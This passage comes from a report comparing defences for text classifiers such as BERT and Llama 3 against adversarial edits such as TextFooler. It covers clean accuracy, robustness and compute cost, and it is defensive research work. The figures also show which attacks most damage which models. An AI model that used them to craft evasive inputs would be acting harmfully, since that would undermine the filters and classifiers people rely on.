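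Their errors suggest that they haven't. Error under attack is the sum of clean error and the share of all texts that the classifier first gets right and the attacker then breaks. For undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, this is

$$80.9\% = 5.5\% + 75.4\%$$

With FreeLB++, the error rate under attack is 48.5%, made up of a 4.9% error rate on clean text and another 43.6 percentage points added by the attack. Both parts fell, but the second is still so large that a defence could remove much of it without changing the error rate on clean text.

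The gain in clean accuracy is small but has some support beyond the 2021 benchmark. FreeLB++ added 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB in that benchmark, and Li and colleagues found gains of 0.6 and 1.0 points on the same datasets in their DiffuseDef experiments, averaged over five training runs. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, FreeLB++ lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy, while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.5% to 45.6%.

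Other defences do lose clean accuracy. In the 2021 benchmark, RanMASK loses 2.8 points on AG News, and ASCC loses 2.2 there and 4.3 on IMDB. Under TextFooler, ASCC gains only 9.1 points on each dataset, far less than FreeLB++. A defence that loses clean accuracy therefore does not necessarily gain much robustness.

Varying the strength of one method makes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness easier to see. On AG News, raising the share of words that RanMASK masks from 5% to 90% lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raises accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 16.4 points.

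PURE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, removes information in a different way. BERT's last layer produces one vector for each token. If $X$ is the matrix of these vectors, PURE finds the single direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their combined size, and subtracts each vector's component in that direction:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

The developer then trains the classifier normally with this step in place. Wang and colleagues expect the step to leave fewer directions in which a small edit has a large effect. On SST2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Clean accuracy fell on five of six datasets, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and stayed the same on the sixth. PURE estimates $v_1$ with random projections, so its scores may vary slightly between queries, and some of the robustness could come from that variation.

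The same experiments show a milder trade-off between two forms of adversarial training, FreeLB and PGD. FreeLB raised BERT's clean accuracy slightly on all six datasets, while PGD lowered it by less than a point on each. Under TextFooler, PGD was more robust than FreeLB on five of the six. FreeLB's milder training perturbations may explain both its higher clean accuracy and its lower robustness.

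### Training costs and running costs

Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa's training on three datasets, using one graphics card. PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, TA-VAT 2.6 to 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.2 to 3.1 times. Label smoothing, Flooding-X and temperature training took at most 1.3 times as long, because they change only the loss. If training time depended only on the number of passes through the network, PGD with five steps would take about six times as long as ordinary training and FreeLB about five times. The measured times differ from these estimates because they also depend on the code and the data.

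The timings did not include FreeLB++, which used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. If each step took as long as a FreeLB step did in these timings, 30 steps would take 13 to 19 times as long as ordinary training. Counting passes instead gives an estimate of 30 times.

Augmentation requires attacking the training set once, then training for longer on the enlarged set. Wang and colleagues added one to four edited copies of every SST2 sentence. Robustness generally improved with more copies but levelled off once the data reached four or five times its original size.

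Other defences take little work to install but slow down every prediction. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) present Sample Shielding, which draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences, and takes a majority vote of their labels. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so a developer can apply it to a classifier run by another company, though that would mean 100 calls for every text. With BERT on IMDB, sampling whole sentences left clean accuracy at about 91% and raised accuracy on texts edited by TextFooler from 1.0% to 78.1%.

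Those edits came from an attack on the unprotected classifier, so they don't show how many harmful edits remain. When the attacker also had Sample Shielding, its success rate fell further, often below 5%. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute this partly to unreliable feedback from the random samples, so the low success rate is poor evidence that the labels are stable. On short news items, BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's edits was only 29.6% with sentence sampling, compared with 75.5% with word sampling.

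The table compares how much computation several kinds of defence need. A run is one pass of a text through the classifier or a model of similar size.

| Defence | Extra training | Work for each text |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT | 2.2 to 10.2 times the usual time | 1 run |
| FreeLB++ | Perhaps 13 to 30 times on AG News | 1 run |
| Label smoothing, Flooding-X, temperature training | At most 1.3 times | 1 run |
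| DNE, SAFER, RanMASK | Training on altered texts or embeddings | 100 runs on AG News, 16 on IMDB |
| Sample Shielding | None with majority voting | 100 runs on 30% of the text |
| Replacing rare words (FGWS) | None | At most 2 runs and table lookups |
| Masking and refilling | Optional joint training | 20 runs |
| DiffuseDef | Adversarial training, then 100 passes through the data for one layer | About 5 runs |
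| Rewriting by a language model | None | One generated text and 1 run |

The better bargain depends on how many texts the service classifies. AG News has 120,000 training items. Four passes through them take about 1.4 million forward runs' worth of computation, if a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward one. Training with 30 steps adds 29 times that amount, or about 42 million runs. Classifying 100 copies of each text adds 99 runs per text, so the two extra costs are equal after

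$$\frac{42{,}000{,}000}{99} \approx 420{,}000 \text{ texts}$$

A busy comment filter would quickly pass that number, and from then on compute-heavy training would take less computation overall than the copies. For a small archive, the copies could take less. A developer can also use fewer copies when traffic is heavy, though this sacrifices some robustness.

### Input filters and combined defences

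Neither benchmark includes an input filter, although Pruthi and colleagues found that a word recogniser protected against misspellings far better than augmentation or adversarial training did. For word substitution, Li and colleagues compared the input filter ATINTER, a trained rewriter, with FreeLB++ in the DiffuseDef paper. ATINTER did better on AG News but worse on IMDB under both TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Under BERT-Attack, it scored 81.0% to FreeLB++'s 44.6% on AG News and 39.0% to 40.6% on IMDB.

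ATINTER's scores are all whole percentages, unlike those of nearly every other defence in the table, so they may come from a sample of only 100 texts. Even with a sample that small, its lead under BERT-Attack on AG News would be too large to be due to chance.

Combining defences makes sense if they fail on different texts. DiffuseDef already combines defences, and Li and colleagues also built it on RSMI, a classifier trained with random smoothing and masking, instead of FreeLB++. On IMDB under TextFooler, RSMI alone scored 60.0% and FreeLB++ 44.2%. With DiffuseDef added, the two classifiers scored 80.9% and 82.1%. These scores are so close that the added layer and the averaging seem to matter more than the choice of adversarial training. In a June 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed still name DiffuseDef as the main baseline for testing diffusion-based attacks on text.

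*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The first refuses an input if the model's first predicted token is too uncertain, the second trains the model to state whether it is sure of its answer, and the third applies PURE. A small network uses 31 features, such as word count and entropy, to choose which defence handles each input.

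On FEVER, where the model checks factual claims, the reported accuracy under attack rises from 24.5% to 89.4%. But the combined system refuses 81.1% of the attacked inputs, and the accuracy covers only the rest. The share of all attacked inputs that get a correct answer is

$$(1 - 0.811) \times 0.894 \approx 16.9\%$$

which is lower than without the defence. On SIQA, the system refuses 96.8% and answers about 3% correctly. This may suit a service that can send refused texts to a moderator. It is much less useful where every text needs a label, and on unattacked FEVER claims the system also refuses 14.1%.

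PURE alone never refuses, and scored 76.3% on attacked FEVER claims. However, it also raised clean accuracy from 51.8% to 81.7%, whereas it usually lowered clean accuracy in BERT, so the undefended Llama may have been a weak baseline. On the HotpotQA dataset, the undefended model scored higher under attack (51.0%) than on clean inputs (44.0%), which is another reason to treat the attack figures with caution. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks designed against the whole system for future work.

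### Large language models as classifiers

The available tests give little support for replacing these defences with a larger model in the hope that it understands edited text better. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a more recent language model than BERT, to classify SST2 sentences. TextFooler cut its accuracy from 93.5% to 5.7%, about the same as BERT's 6.3% under the same attack. Howe and colleagues likewise found that size alone did not reliably protect models from appended strings.

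PURE also helped Qwen2.5 less than it helped BERT. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Removing five raised accuracy under TextFooler by only another half point and lowered clean accuracy to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects of an edit spread over more directions in models like Qwen2.5.

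The kind of edit matters for large models too. On FEVER, the undefended Llama 3 was 35.0% accurate under TextFooler's synonym swaps, 11.7% under character edits and 2.4% under TextBugger. For BERT on SST2, TextBugger did less damage than TextFooler. These tests used different tasks and attack versions, so they don't establish a general difference between the models, but they do show that spelling attacks can still greatly reduce a large model's accuracy.

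Asking a language model for a label without training it on the task can also reduce clean accuracy. In Wang and Lin's tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 89.5% on SST2 and 76.9% on paraphrase pairs, compared with 91.5% and 84.4% for BERT. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-3.5 scored up to 98% on SST2 with five examples in the prompt, but no more than 78% on the paraphrases. All these models date from 2024 or before, and the comparison doesn't test them under attack.

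An 8-billion-parameter model has about 73 times as many parameters as BERT, so it needs about 73 times the computation per token. With a similar amount of computation, a service could use BERT to classify about 73 altered copies of each text.
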